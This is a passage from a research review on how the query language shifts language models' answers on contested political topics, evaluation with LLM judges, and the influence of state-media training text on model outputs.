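Whoever scores the answers should not know which language the user asked in. With free text, that means translating all the answers into one language first. Translation can lose the differences in tone that matter, such as the difference between "rejoined" and "annexed", so bilingual readers should also score a sample in the original languages and compare the results.

When there are thousands of answers to score, researchers usually use another language model, called a judge. The judge's scores also depend on the language. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave judges the same questions and answers, professionally translated into 23 languages, and asked for ratings from 1 to 5. Average ratings differed by about half a point between languages. Answers in Hindi and Hebrew scored highest, while those in English and several other western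 European languages scored low. In general, languages with less text on the web got higher ratings.

These ratings measured quality, so the same half-point difference may not apply to political stance. But a study with such a judge could report a language effect for a model whose answers were identical in every language. The usual test of a judge would miss this problem because the judge only has to pick the better of two answers in the same language, which judges mostly did correctly in every language.

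Comparing an English answer directly with one in another language doesn't avoid the difficulty. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which studies such comparisons, had to swap the order of the answers because position also affects judges' verdicts. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges gave inconsistent verdicts on parallel texts, especially in languages with little training text. The most direct check is to translate a few dozen answers into every language in the study and see whether the judge's scores change. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) uses this kind of test for English and Chinese.

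A judge may also have political leanings. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) treats these leanings as inseparable from the labels a judge assigns, and takes a majority vote among three judges from China, the European Union and the United States. Abboud and colleagues had a second judge rescore every pair of answers, then hid the countries' names from both judges in some pairs. Hiding the names changed the scores only slightly.

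Agreement between judges is only partial evidence that their labels are reliable. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), two judges gave the same label to 93.9 per cent of 27,828 answers, and the researchers excluded the disputed answers from their analysis of stance. If disputes are more common in one language, excluding them could create a difference between languages, so the researchers sensibly also reported the results under each judge alone. Judges can also agree because they share a bias, and Zhou and colleagues' judges largely favoured the same languages.

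Human ratings are therefore still necessary. For *IssueBench* (2025), two researchers labelled 500 answers by hand, disagreed on only 14, and used the labels to choose the best of 13 candidate judges. Judges do not always match people well. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the average score of three judges correlated at only 0.626 with human ratings on 100 deliberately difficult answers. A study of language effects needs human ratings in every language it covers, because a judge that is accurate in English may not be accurate in Romansh.

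### Counting refusals separately

A refusal can't be placed on a scale of opinion, so including it in an average distorts the result, but leaving it out can too. In the Swiss study, 82 per cent of Mistral Large's answers in Romansh were yes, compared with 17 per cent in German. But the model had refused 42 per cent of the Romansh questions, so the 82 per cent is based on about 28 answers. The share would be about 48 per cent if every refusal counted as a no, and about 90 per cent if every refusal counted as a yes. Reporting this range is better than choosing one treatment. Here even the lowest figure is far above the German one, so the gap remains however the Romansh refusals are counted.

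Refusal rates can also differ by language. Given only a short summary, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 per cent of the referendum questions in German and 54 per cent in Romansh. With the government's full booklet, its refusal rate fell to 13 per cent. The largest difference in Gemini's behaviour was in its refusals, which a study reporting only the votes would have missed.

Neutral answers raise a similar problem. In the US–China audit, ByteDance's Seed model gave a neutral answer 57.7 per cent of the time, and more often on the Belt and Road Initiative (79.7 per cent) than on trade (27.3 per cent). When Guey and colleagues left those answers out, the model's average position was −1.70, further towards China than the main score of any model in the study. It is hard to tell from a number whether neutral answers are an honest "it depends" or an evasion, so someone has to read a sample of them.

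### Subtracting the ordinary variation

For one question and two languages, the calculation is

language effect = D(between) − D(within)

D(between) is the average distance between an answer in one language and an answer in the other. D(within) is the average distance between two answers in the same language to differently worded versions of the question. The researcher calculates D(within) for each language and takes the mean. The distance between two scored answers is the difference between their scores. For answers without scores, the distance can be 0 when they make the same claim and 1 when they make different ones.

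The pairs of prompts within a language must differ in wording, because prompts in different languages always do. A researcher who used repeats of a single prompt as the baseline would count the effect of wording as part of the effect of language.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Russia and Ukraine blame each other for the destruction of the Kakhovka dam in 2023. Suppose a researcher asks a model who destroyed it and scores the answers from 0 (accepts Ukraine's account entirely) to 10 (accepts Russia's account entirely). To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that repeated runs of the same wording always get the same score.

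| Invented scores | First wording | Second wording | Third wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Russian | 6 | 5 | 4 |

With only the first wording, the gap is 4 points and seems reliable because every repeat gives the same result. With all three wordings, the average distance across the nine pairs of English and Russian scores is 2 points. The three pairs within English are 1, 1 and 2 points apart, an average of 1.33, and the average within Russian is the same. The language effect is therefore 2 − 1.33 = 0.67 points, a sixth of the original gap.

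The average score is still 3 in English and 5 in Russian. This difference is worth reporting too, because a distance doesn't show which way the answers moved.

To find out whether chance could explain the 0.67, the researcher can ignore the languages and divide the six scores into two groups of three in every possible way. There are ten ways, and two of them give a result this large, so the evidence for a language effect is weak. With three wordings per language, no result could be rarer than one in ten. Four wordings per language allow 35 divisions, which is enough for a convincing result on a single question. With only three, the researcher has to combine many questions. Running each of the six prompts a thousand times would not help, because there would still be only six wordings.

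For yes-or-no questions, the formula for the language effect simplifies to (p − q)², where p and q are the probabilities that the model answers yes in each language. If the model answers yes 60 per cent of the time in one language and 80 per cent in the other, the effect is 0.04. That looks negligible, so the percentages should appear next to it.

Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, made this kind of comparison for the reasoning that models write out before an answer, using test questions in science, other academic subjects and common sense. On 272 of 337 questions, the English explanations for the original question and a paraphrase resembled each other more than the English and foreign-language explanations did. Changing the language therefore mattered more than changing the wording, but the average difference was only 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study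 used one paraphrase per question and never repeated an identical prompt, so it can't separate the effect of wording from chance variation between runs.

Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained some models on English text and others on a Spanish translation of the same text, so the true difference between them should have been close to zero. On multiple-choice tests, the usual scoring method showed a gap of more than 2 points. The gap fell below 1 point when the researchers gave each answer option several wordings and counted only the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. This method shows whether a model has learned a fact in at least one wording. For contested facts, the average over wordings is usually more relevant, because users don't know which wording works best.

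Subtraction can't remove an error that all the translations share. If every translator renders kimchi as *paocai*, the formula counts the result as a language effect. Only a careful look at the questions can reveal this kind of item bias.

### Three studies, three instruments

Three studies of political opinion in several languages reach rather different conclusions, partly because they differ in their questions, wording and allowed answers. Two are the Political Compass and Swiss referendum studies. The third, *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025), used statements from European websites that match voters with parties.

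| | Levy Yeyati and colleagues | Weeber and colleagues | Barmettler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models compared | 5 | 6, after screening 15 | 8, after one refused nearly everything |
| Languages | English, Spanish, French | English, German, French, Spanish, Italian | German, French, Italian, Romansh |
| Questions | 62 Political Compass statements | 239 policy statements | 48 Swiss referendums |
| Answers allowed | Four levels of agreement | Agree or disagree | Yes or no |
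| Wordings per language | 2 in English, 3 in the others | 72 combinations of statement and instructions | 1 official text, at three lengths |
| Runs per prompt | 4 | 30 | 1, at temperature zero |
| Main result | 4 to 5 of 10 model rankings reversed | Few differences | Same vote in all four languages on 50.0 to 97.9 per cent of referendums |

Levy Yeyati and colleagues compared each pair of models to see which was further right or more authoritarian. Four or five of the ten pairs were ordered differently in Spanish or French than in English, depending on the language and the axis. All four economic reversals in Spanish come from Mistral Large, which had the most right-wing economic score of the five models in English (−4.87) and the most left-wing in Spanish (−6.59). Some other reversals are between models that were nearly tied, such as GPT-4o and Mistral Large, which were 0.064 points apart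 on the social axis in English.

Wording had a large effect on individual results. GPT-3.5 was 2.125 points further right on the economic axis in Spanish than in English. The gap was even larger with DeepL's translation (2.656) but fell to almost zero (−0.031) when the researchers reworded the test in both languages, so trying a second translation would not have been enough to show that the gap depended on wording. Rewording also produced new gaps. Four of the five models were robustly further left in Spanish than in English, compared with one under the official wording. With a different questionnaire, the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test, differences between languages remained but often appeared in different models. The study is good evidence that scores in different languages are not interchangeable, but its results vary too much with wording to establish that any particular model leans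 right in Spanish.

Before comparing languages, Weeber and colleagues checked whether a model's stance stayed the same across repeated sampling, paraphrases, different instructions and reordered answers, and whether it reversed when they negated the statement or replaced it with its opposite. They kept only the models that passed at least half of these six tests on average. Overall, the models' answers in the other four languages did not differ significantly from their answers in English. The clearest exception was environmental protection, which the models supported more strongly in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. Training two of the models on English political preferences shifted their answers in all five languages together.

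The screening probably made large differences less likely, since an unstable model can produce a gap between languages by chance. But the tests measured stability within each language, so a model with one firm view in French and another in English could have passed. GPT-3.5's results in the two studies are hard to reconcile without considering the different tests used. On the Political Compass, it moved 4.8 points to the right between English and French, and still moved 2.6 points after rewording. On Weeber and colleagues' statements, it differed significantly between languages in at most two of eight policy areas. Averaging over 72 wordings is the more trustworthy method, but those results cover only fairly concrete policies in five large European languages, and could differ for a dispute between Russia and Ukraine.

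Barmettler's referendum questions are more concrete still, and the Swiss government wrote the texts in all four languages. GPT-5.4 voted the same way in every language on 97.9 per cent of the referendums, Llama 4 Maverick on 58.3 per cent and Mistral Large on 50.0 per cent. These percentages make the models look less stable than they are, because a different vote in just one of the four languages counts as inconsistency. If each vote independently departed from the model's usual answer about one time in six, the model would be consistent on roughly 50 per cent of referendums.

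There was also only one official text for each language, so the study can't separate the effect of changing the language from the effect of rewording the text. The closest substitute is a comparison of texts of different lengths. When Barmettler gave the models a short summary, a longer one and the full booklet, their votes agreed across all three on 81 to 96 per cent of referendums. Several models were around 80 per cent consistent across the four languages, so for them changing the language may have mattered little more than lengthening the text. Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick fell well below that range and were the only models with statistically significant differences between languages. Llama voted yes on 94 per cent of the referendums in Italian but on no more than 65 per cent in any other language.

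GPT-5.4 may answer consistently across languages because it memorised the referendum results, rather than because it has a settled judgement. Its German votes matched the results of 97.9 per cent of the referendums, most of which had probably been in the news before its training ended. Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy on votes held after a model's release, but that check covered only six models and very few votes. Referendums held after the model's training would be a better test.

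## How large the differences are on wars, territory and inventions

The query language should matter more for wars and border disputes, where each side often has its own language, than for referendums and party policies, which mostly divide people within a country. Audits of such disputes have found effects ranging from almost no change in the answers to a switch of sides, with one model favoring Greece when asked in Greek and Türkiye when asked in Turkish.

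### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, by Maxim Chupilkin, is the audit that covers the most languages. In September 2026, Chupilkin gave ten pairs of statements about the war in Ukraine to GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 112 languages. In one pair, the first statement says that Russia's historical ties to Crimea are a legitimate basis for its claim to the peninsula, and the second says that Ukraine's internationally recognised borders are a legitimate basis for its claim. Each model rated its agreement with every statement ten times in each language, which produced 67,200 ratings.

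A language's balance is the models' average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus their average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones. It can range from −100 (full agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements and none with the pro-Russian ones) to 100 (the reverse).

The balance favoured Ukraine in every language, from −70.49 in Ukrainian to −27.31 in Sango, an official language of the Central African Republic. Swedish scored −53.87, Russian −44.97 and Mandarin −42.72. Most of the 25.5-point gap between Ukrainian and Russian exists because Ukrainian is far from the other languages, while Russian is close to the average. When Chupilkin gave each country the average score of its official languages, the mean across countries was −47.92, only 3 points from the Russian score.

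On balance, the models took Ukraine's side in Russian too, but less firmly. Many of the statements are judgements, such as whether sanctions are justified, so a weaker score doesn't mean a model said anything false.

Chupilkin compared the country scores with three outside measures. A positive correlation in the table means that countries tend to score higher on that measure when answers in their languages lean more towards Russia.

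| Outside measure | Countries | Correlation with the balance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the public with a favourable view of Russia, spring 2024 | 35 | 0.569 |
| Not supporting Ukraine in six United Nations votes, 2022–2023 | 183 | 0.384 |
| Aid to Ukraine relative to the size of the economy | 41 | −0.707 |

Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, which is about a third for public opinion, a seventh for the votes and half for aid. Chupilkin's confidence intervals are fairly narrow (0.441 to 0.623 for public opinion), but they account only for the choice of statements and variation between runs. Treating the 35 countries as a sample too would widen the interval to roughly 0.29 to 0.76.

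Many countries share a language and therefore a score, which could inflate the correlations. But when Chupilkin merged countries with identical sets of languages, all three correlations became slightly stronger. The three models also ranked countries in broadly similar order, so the cause of the pattern is probably not specific to one company.

### Weak ability as a rival explanation

All three models handle some languages much better than others. In a language it handles poorly, a model may fail to distinguish the two statements in a pair and rate both near the middle or both high. The two ratings then roughly cancel out, which moves the balance towards zero. Every balance in this audit is negative, so this looks like a move towards Russia.

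Suppose that a model understands a share *w* of the statements and rates the others without regard to their side. Then

observed balance = *w* × true balance

If the true balance in Sango were the same as the average country's, −47.92, a *w* of 0.57 would produce the observed −27.31. Models that correctly interpreted a little over half of the Sango statements could therefore get this score without any difference in political leaning.

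The Russia-leaning end of the ranking fits this explanation well. After the Central African Republic, it includes Mali, the Maldives, Algeria and Laos, and the audit covered Bambara, Dhivehi, Tamazight and Lao, all of which have little text online. Chupilkin points instead to Russia's military ties with the Central African Republic, Mali and Algeria. But the Central African Republic has two official languages, Sango and French. If its score of −38.25 is the average of the two, French must have scored about −49, close to the average for all countries. The country's apparent leaning would then come entirely from Sango, the language the models handle least well.

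Weak ability in a language can't explain the most pro-Ukrainian scores. Latvia, Lithuania, Estonia and Poland have the highest after Ukraine, even though there is far less text in Latvian or Estonian than in Mandarin. There is also more text in Russian than in Ukrainian, yet the Russian score is closer to zero, which is the opposite of what weak ability would produce. The correlation with aid is probably the most reliable of the three, because most of the large donors have languages that models handle well. The correlation with United Nations votes is the most doubtful, because it includes many African and Asian countries that abstained and whose languages have little text.

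Machine translation makes the results for small languages even harder to interpret. Chupilkin checked the translations automatically but says this doesn't establish that they mean the same thing. The audit also had no undisputed statements as controls. If a model could distinguish "Paris is the capital of France" from "Lyon is the capital of France" in Sango only about half the time, its Sango score on Ukraine would be weak evidence of its position on Ukraine.

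A model can also do badly in a language it understands. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a February 2026 test of six commercial chatbots on 2,100 questions drawn from same-day reports by six BBC regional services. Average accuracy was between 88.9 and 91.3 per cent for five of the services, including the Russian, Arabic and Turkish ones, but only 79.3 per cent for Hindi. The questions differed between services, so the scores don't measure the effect of asking the same question in another language. But they show that errors can vary by language on questions with no political side.

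The researchers concluded that the chatbots read Hindi well. The problem was in the search, because when a chatbot could not find the Hindi article, it often answered from an English page on a similar subject. Asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, one chatbot answered 10 per cent, based on an English page that gave 10 to 12 per cent. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7 per cent. Across all the Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any other site.

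This kind of failure could reduce the differences between languages on contested facts, because people asking in different languages would get answers from the same English pages. It probably doesn't explain the Sango score, since Chupilkin's models were rating statements and didn't have to find an article.

### Documented events

People can honestly disagree about Chupilkin's statements, but the evidence is strong on the questions in *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026), such as whether Ukraine staged the Bucha massacre and whether it had secret American-funded bioweapon laboratories. This Policy Genome audit from January 2026 put seven questions to six chatbots in English, Ukrainian and Russian.

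ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answered 86 to 95 per cent of the questions correctly and never endorsed Russian propaganda outright. They presented an established fact as a matter of perspective in 5 to 19 per cent of cases, or one to four of each chatbot's 21 answers.

DeepSeek used the Kremlin's terms in 29 per cent of its Russian answers, calling Ukraine's Maidan revolution a "coup" and the invasion a "special military operation". Samokhodskyi reports that its English and Ukrainian answers were entirely accurate, while Nilsson-Julien reports that they were mostly fully or partly accurate. There were only seven questions per language, so 29 per cent is two answers. If two such answers were placed at random among DeepSeek's 21, both would be in Russian one time in ten. The result justifies testing DeepSeek again with many more questions, but it is not strong evidence of a pattern.

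Alice, the Yandex assistant, endorsed Kremlin propaganda in six of its seven Russian answers (86 per cent) and refused to answer six of the same seven questions in English. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The refusals are consistent with the developer restricting what Alice can say, which its overwritten answer about Bucha also suggested.

Samokhodskyi's commentary suggests that Russian state media has heavily influenced how some models answer in Russian. The audit can't test that, and its method page, *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, says the audit does not aim to infer causality.

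*Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested four open models that share a base model but were further trained for different language communities. The questions covered ten narratives from Russian wartime propaganda, including the denial of atrocities in Bucha and Mariupol. When asked in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted the disinformation least, and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most firmly. One possible reason is that the Ukrainian-oriented model's extra training in Ukrainian did little to improve its answers in Russian.

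### The same facts in a different tone

Two answers can agree on every fact and still lead a reader to opposite conclusions. In *The Language You Ask In*, Smirnov (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 a statement that Ukrainian campaign groups and think tanks published in May 2019, shortly after Volodymyr Zelensky became president. The statement listed "red lines" for the new government. Smirnov asked for an analysis in Russian and in Ukrainian, using the same series of three prompts.

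Both analyses correctly identified the date, the kinds of groups that had signed and Zelensky's 73 per cent of the vote. The Russian one called the signatories a "quasi-elite" engaged in "ideological supervision" and concluded that their purpose was not to defend democracy. The Ukrainian one called them a professionalised civic elite and "watchdogs". Smirnov points out that the Ukrainian version is not neutral either, because it draws on a liberal tradition that approves of such groups.

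The contrast is striking, but Smirnov held only one conversation in each language. The three prompts aren't separate tests, because a model that has just written "quasi-elite" will tend to stay consistent with it. Smirnov acknowledges that random variation could explain part of the difference, but still concludes that language alone can produce opposed political readings. One pair of conversations can't establish that. Fifty conversations in each language would be cheap to run and would show whether the contrast is typical.

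Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, measured tone on a much larger scale. They collected 60 political issues from American and Chinese news, half concerning each country, and gave each of four models 36,000 requests to write about them in English and Chinese. The requests resembled ordinary ones, such as for a letter, a novel plot or a report outline. The researchers compared another model's labels with human ones on 500 texts, then used that model to label every text on a scale from wholly positive to wholly negative.

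| Wholly positive texts | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 22.1% | 10.2% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 7.0% | 16.7% | 10.7% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.9% | 30.2% | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Qwen 3 | 6.3% | 29.5% | 4.1% | 9.2% |

All four models wrote more favourably about China in Chinese. A larger share of their texts about American issues was also wholly positive in Chinese, so part of the change may be a generally warmer style. On average, the wholly positive share rose by 17 percentage points for China and 6 for the United States, which leaves about 11 points specific to China. This subtraction is rough because some of the American issues, such as China and Russia's cooperation against the United States, are also about China.

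Lim and Röttger also compared the effect of language with that of the developer's country. Across all the issues, switching between English and Chinese changed the texts slightly more than switching between American and Chinese models did. Language mattered most on Chinese issues, including Xi Jinping's style of government, and the developer's country mattered more on many American ones. Even so, neutral was the most common label for every model in both languages.

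### Counting the dead

Death tolls are easier to compare across languages than tone. For *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT* (2025), Christoph Steinert and Daniel Kazenwadel asked an early ChatGPT model how many people had died in airstrikes. On average, its figures were 34 per cent higher in Arabic than in Hebrew. At that rate, a strike with 50 deaths in the Hebrew answer would have 67 in the Arabic one.

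Both numbers could lie within the range of published estimates, but a user who sees only one doesn't see the range. The researchers also compared Turkish with Kurdish, where one language is again spoken mainly by the side that carried out the strikes. The model they used is several generations old, and current chatbots can often look up a casualty report, so the 34 per cent may not apply to them. The experiment would be worth repeating because the answers are numbers, so nobody has to judge their tone.

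### Inventions

The most careful measurement of selection concerns disputes over credit for inventions and discoveries. In June 2026, Guey and colleagues asked eleven models, in twelve languages, who had invented or discovered 21 things, and collected 75,896 usable answers. For each claimant, they compared how often the models named that claimant in the language of the claimant's country with how often they did so in the other eleven.

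| Claimant | Invention | Language of the claimant's country | Named in that language | Named in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov | Radio | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng | Movable type | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont | Aeroplane | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Philipp Reis | Telephone | German | 65% | 51% |
| Choe Yun-ui | Movable type | Korean | 71% | 59% |
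| Antonio Meucci | Telephone | Italian | 89% | 83% |
| Wright brothers | Aeroplane | English | 99% | 98% |
| Isaac Newton | Calculus | English | 100% | 100% |

Popov has the largest gap, at 37 percentage points. Across all 49 main claimants, asking in the matching language multiplied the odds of a mention by 1.80 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.33 to 2.43). At that ratio, a claimant whom the models would otherwise name in half their answers would appear in about 64 per cent. The effect was stronger for open questions such as "Who invented the radio?", with an odds ratio of 3.01. Open questions are probably closer to what people ask than questions that name two rivals.

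The researchers ruled out several other explanations. Answers in the matching language were slightly shorter on average, so the models weren't just listing more people. The effect was smaller but still clear among claimants whose names use the Latin alphabet, so it wasn't only due to the judge missing transliterated names such as Popov. Language made little or no difference for magnetic resonance imaging, whose rival claimants all belong to English-speaking countries.

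The models named the famous English-speaking inventors nearly every time, whatever the language, so the language of the question mainly affected how often they named other inventors. Someone who asks about the aeroplane in Portuguese will almost certainly hear of the Wright brothers, and is more likely to hear of Santos-Dumont than someone who asks in English.

Only 4.6 per cent of all answers presented one claimant as settled fact and left out every rival. The rate was 23.6 per cent for insulin, 16.2 per cent for the liquid-fuel rocket and 0.8 per cent for radio. The insulin answers often credited Frederick Banting and left out the Romanian claimant Nicolae Paulescu. A person who asks about radio in English therefore nearly always learns that the credit is disputed, but often doesn't learn that Popov is one of the claimants.

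The rate also depended on the model. Grok 4.3 and Qwen 3.6 Plus left out all rivals in 11 to 12 per cent of answers, compared with 1 to 2 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite. Some of this difference is due to length, since shorter answers name fewer people.

### Territory and other disputes

A model has less room to mention every claimant when the question is who owns a piece of land, particularly if the researcher requires a single answer. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) was the first large audit of this kind. Its BorderLines dataset contains multiple-choice questions about 251 disputed territories, written in English and in the language of each country that claims the territory, for a total of 49 languages.

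The researchers took the territories with a known controller and counted how often the model named the controlling country. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 did so 76.9 per cent of the time in that country's language and 63.2 per cent of the time in its rivals' languages. The researchers divided the gap by the second figure, which gives (76.9 − 63.2) / 63.2, or about 22 per cent. A model that gave the same answers in every language would score zero.

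GPT-4's answer changed with the language for some territories but not for others. It assigned Crimea to Russia in Russian and to Ukraine in Ukrainian, though the Russian answer also mentioned Ukraine's international recognition. But it assigned the Golan Heights to Israel in both Hebrew and Arabic, and Taiwan to the government in Taipei in both the simplified script used in mainland China and the traditional script used in Taiwan. The audit used machine translation and took one answer per question at temperature zero, so we can't tell from it how much of the 22 per cent would remain if the questions were worded differently.

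In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek, about 24 political issues. They put each question in three wordings and took the majority answer. Seven of the issues were disputes between countries with different languages, and seven models could answer the translated questions, giving 49 combinations of model and dispute. In 18 of these (36.7 per cent), the model's stance reversed between the two languages. For example, GPT-4o-mini gave opposite answers about the Aegean islands in Greek and Turkish.

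That is a high rate, but rewording alone also changed some answers. On Kashmir, six of the seven models gave different answers to different phrasings of the English question, so a reversal between Hindi and Urdu would be weak evidence that language made the difference. Across all the issues, translation changed a model's English stance in 30 of 126 cases (24 per cent). For the same models, reversing the English question, for instance by asking whether Russia was "unjustified" instead of "justified", changed it in 15 of 168 cases (9 per cent). Language probably had an effect of its own, though a dispute translated into two languages had two chances to count as a change.

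The translations may have contributed to the differences. Alali and colleagues print a sample Russian question about the war that misspells "Russia" and omits "justified", so it reads roughly as which side "came out" in the conflict. Even so, none of the seven models changed its answer that Ukraine was justified. On Crimea, only DeepSeek's majority answer changed with the method of asking. The other six models' majority answers always favoured Ukraine, although Gemini gave the opposite answer to at least one wording of the direct question. GPT-4's two answers about Crimea in 2023 may therefore be a poor guide to current models.

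Even when the prompt's language changes the answer, the change doesn't always favour the country where that language is spoken. When Kim and Kim asked about four East Asian disputes, including the Dokdo/Takeshima islands and the women whom Japan's wartime army forced into sexual slavery, Korean prompts often produced answers that agreed with South Korea. Japanese prompts rarely produced answers that agreed with Japan, and many of the answers were neutral or sided with South Korea.

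The 2025 study *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, which reported only marginal differences, covered 109 historical events, such as the Opium Wars and the Cuban Missile Crisis. The researchers gave four models a neutral description of each event and two countries' views of it, then asked which view was correct. The models could also answer that both were right or both were wrong.

Its tables show some large changes for individual models. For the 14 events that involved the United States and China, GPT-4o-mini chose the American view 78.6 per cent of the time in English and 57.1 per cent in Chinese, a difference of only three events. The Russian model GigaChat-Max also moved away from the American view in Chinese, but Qwen 2.5 and Llama 4 Maverick moved towards it. Averaged over the four models, the American view fell from 52 per cent in English to 50 per cent in Chinese, and the Chinese view rose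 from 20 to 29 per cent. "Marginal" is a fair description of the first change but perhaps slightly understates the second.

The design probably made the differences smaller than they would be in ordinary use, where someone who asks a chatbot about the Opium Wars doesn't usually supply the British and Chinese positions first. Each prompt contained both countries' arguments, so a model did not have to supply either from memory, and the query language had less influence on what it considered. Guey and colleagues similarly found that naming a second inventor in the question made the answer much less likely to omit all the rivals.

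### Contradiction, selection and tone

The audits used different questions and scales, so their results can't be combined into one figure for how much language matters, but they can be sorted by the kind of difference they found.

| Kind of difference | Main evidence | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Alali and colleagues: opposite sides in 18 of 49 combinations of model and dispute. GPT-4 in 2023: two owners for Crimea | The models had to pick a side, and rewording changed some answers too |
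| Selection | Guey and colleagues: odds of naming a claimant 1.8 times higher in the matching language | Popov's 37-point gap is far larger than most, and the disputes are low in stakes |
| Tone or strength of agreement | Lim and Röttger: wholly positive texts about China up by 17 points in Chinese. Chupilkin: every language leans towards Ukraine, by different amounts | Chinese texts were warmer in general, and weak ability can weaken agreement |

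Differences in tone or strength of agreement appear to be the most common, and they occur even where models take the same side in every language, as in Chupilkin's audit. Differences in selection appear to be the second most common. Contradictions arise mostly from questions that allow only two answers. When Guey and colleagues let models answer freely, 95.4 per cent of the answers mentioned a rival or said that the credit was disputed, which leaves little room for contradiction between languages.

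This order might not hold for every chatbot. Alice's answers in Russian endorsed claims that the evidence contradicts, so they differed in more than tone. The order also might not hold for subjects on which the models give no settled answer. GPT-5 and other models from the same period agreed about who was justified in Ukraine in every language the researchers used, but several of them favored different sides in different languages over the Aegean islands, a dispute that gets far less attention in most of the world's news.

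## Testing whether the text in each language is the cause

The corpus explanation can account for a language effect only if the training data contains text that makes the claim, the model has learned it, adding more of that text changes the model's answers, and the change is largest in the language of the text. If pro-Beijing articles in Chinese shifted answers equally in every language, they would make the model's answers more favorable to Beijing, but they couldn't explain a gap between Chinese and English.

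Waight and colleagues tested all four in six studies that *Nature* published in May 2026. Five of the studies concern China, where earlier research had traced individual newspaper articles to government scripts.

### Finding the text and showing that models learned it

The researchers began with the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset built from web pages. They compared these with about 530,000 scripted newspaper articles and nearly 200,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. Two documents matched if they shared enough five-word sequences to suggest copying. About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, or 1.64 per cent, matched.

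The share was much higher among documents that mentioned particular Chinese leaders or political institutions, where between 3.28 and 23.98 per cent matched. Documents about football or the weather stayed close to the overall rate. The political rates are the relevant ones because a model presumably learns about Xi mostly from text that mentions him.

Waight and colleagues also report that documents matching state media outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. But they counted the Wikipedia pages by web address, which misses copies on other sites. A fairer comparison, in which they searched for Wikipedia's text the same way as for state media, gave a ratio of about 12 to 1.

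Only about 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Most were other web pages that contained a passage of official wording, often next to unrelated material, so a match doesn't show that the page is a reprint, or even that its author agrees with the passage. A developer who removed every government and news site from the training data would therefore miss most of this text.

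Companies don't publish the training data of their commercial models, so the researchers tested five of these models for memorisation. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web text, gave each model the first ten words of each phrase, and checked whether it produced a near-copy of the rest. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the state phrases, at least as high a rate as for the other phrases. Many of the state phrases are slogans, which a model could have picked up from almost any official document. But the models also reproduced some passages picked at random from scripted articles, which is better evidence that the articles themselves were in the training data.

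*Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, extends the test to ten newer models and reports higher rates. Part of the increase may come from the method, because the newer models were told to continue the text without comment and were allowed replies four times as long. Comparing the two kinds of phrase within each model avoids this problem, and the newer models still completed the state phrases more often.

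### Adding the text and comparing the answers

In the experiment where Llama 2 13b came to call China a democracy, one copy of the model was trained on scripted news. For comparison, a second was trained on other articles in state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by subject, year and length, and a third on Chinese web pages without state-coordinated passages. All three then had the same post-training in English. The researchers asked each copy 144 questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether the copy's answer or the original model's was more favourable to the Chinese government.

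After only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 per cent of the time. The other newspaper articles and the web pages also moved the answers in the government's favour, but by less. Because the two sets of newspaper articles covered similar subjects in the same years, the extra effect of scripted news probably comes from the government's wording. The effect of the web pages suggests that Chinese text can shift answers even without passages scripted by the state, which supports the broader explanation that answers differ because the text in each language differs.

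One question was whether local elections in China are fair and just. The original model answered that they were "to a certain extent". The copy trained on scripted news answered that they were fair and that the government severely punished misconduct. The copy trained on other newspapers also answered that they were fair, but that candidates needed government approval. The copy trained on web pages answered that China had a multi-party system, which may just be a mistake by a small model with weak Chinese.

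The experiment shows that this text can change a model's answers, but not how much it has changed those of commercial models. Recent training data influences a model more, and Llama 2 was trained on the new articles last. Its training data also contained little other Chinese text to counteract them. Repeating the experiment with Llama 3.1 led to the same conclusion. However, the effect shrank when the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese. Commercial developers presumably do some post-training in Chinese, so the same amount of state media may affect their models less.

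### Answers in traditional Chinese

The researchers also put the 144 questions, in other languages and scripts, to the model trained on scripted news. The effect was strongest in simplified Chinese, the script the articles were written in, followed by traditional Chinese, Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese answers changed less. English answers also became somewhat more favourable.

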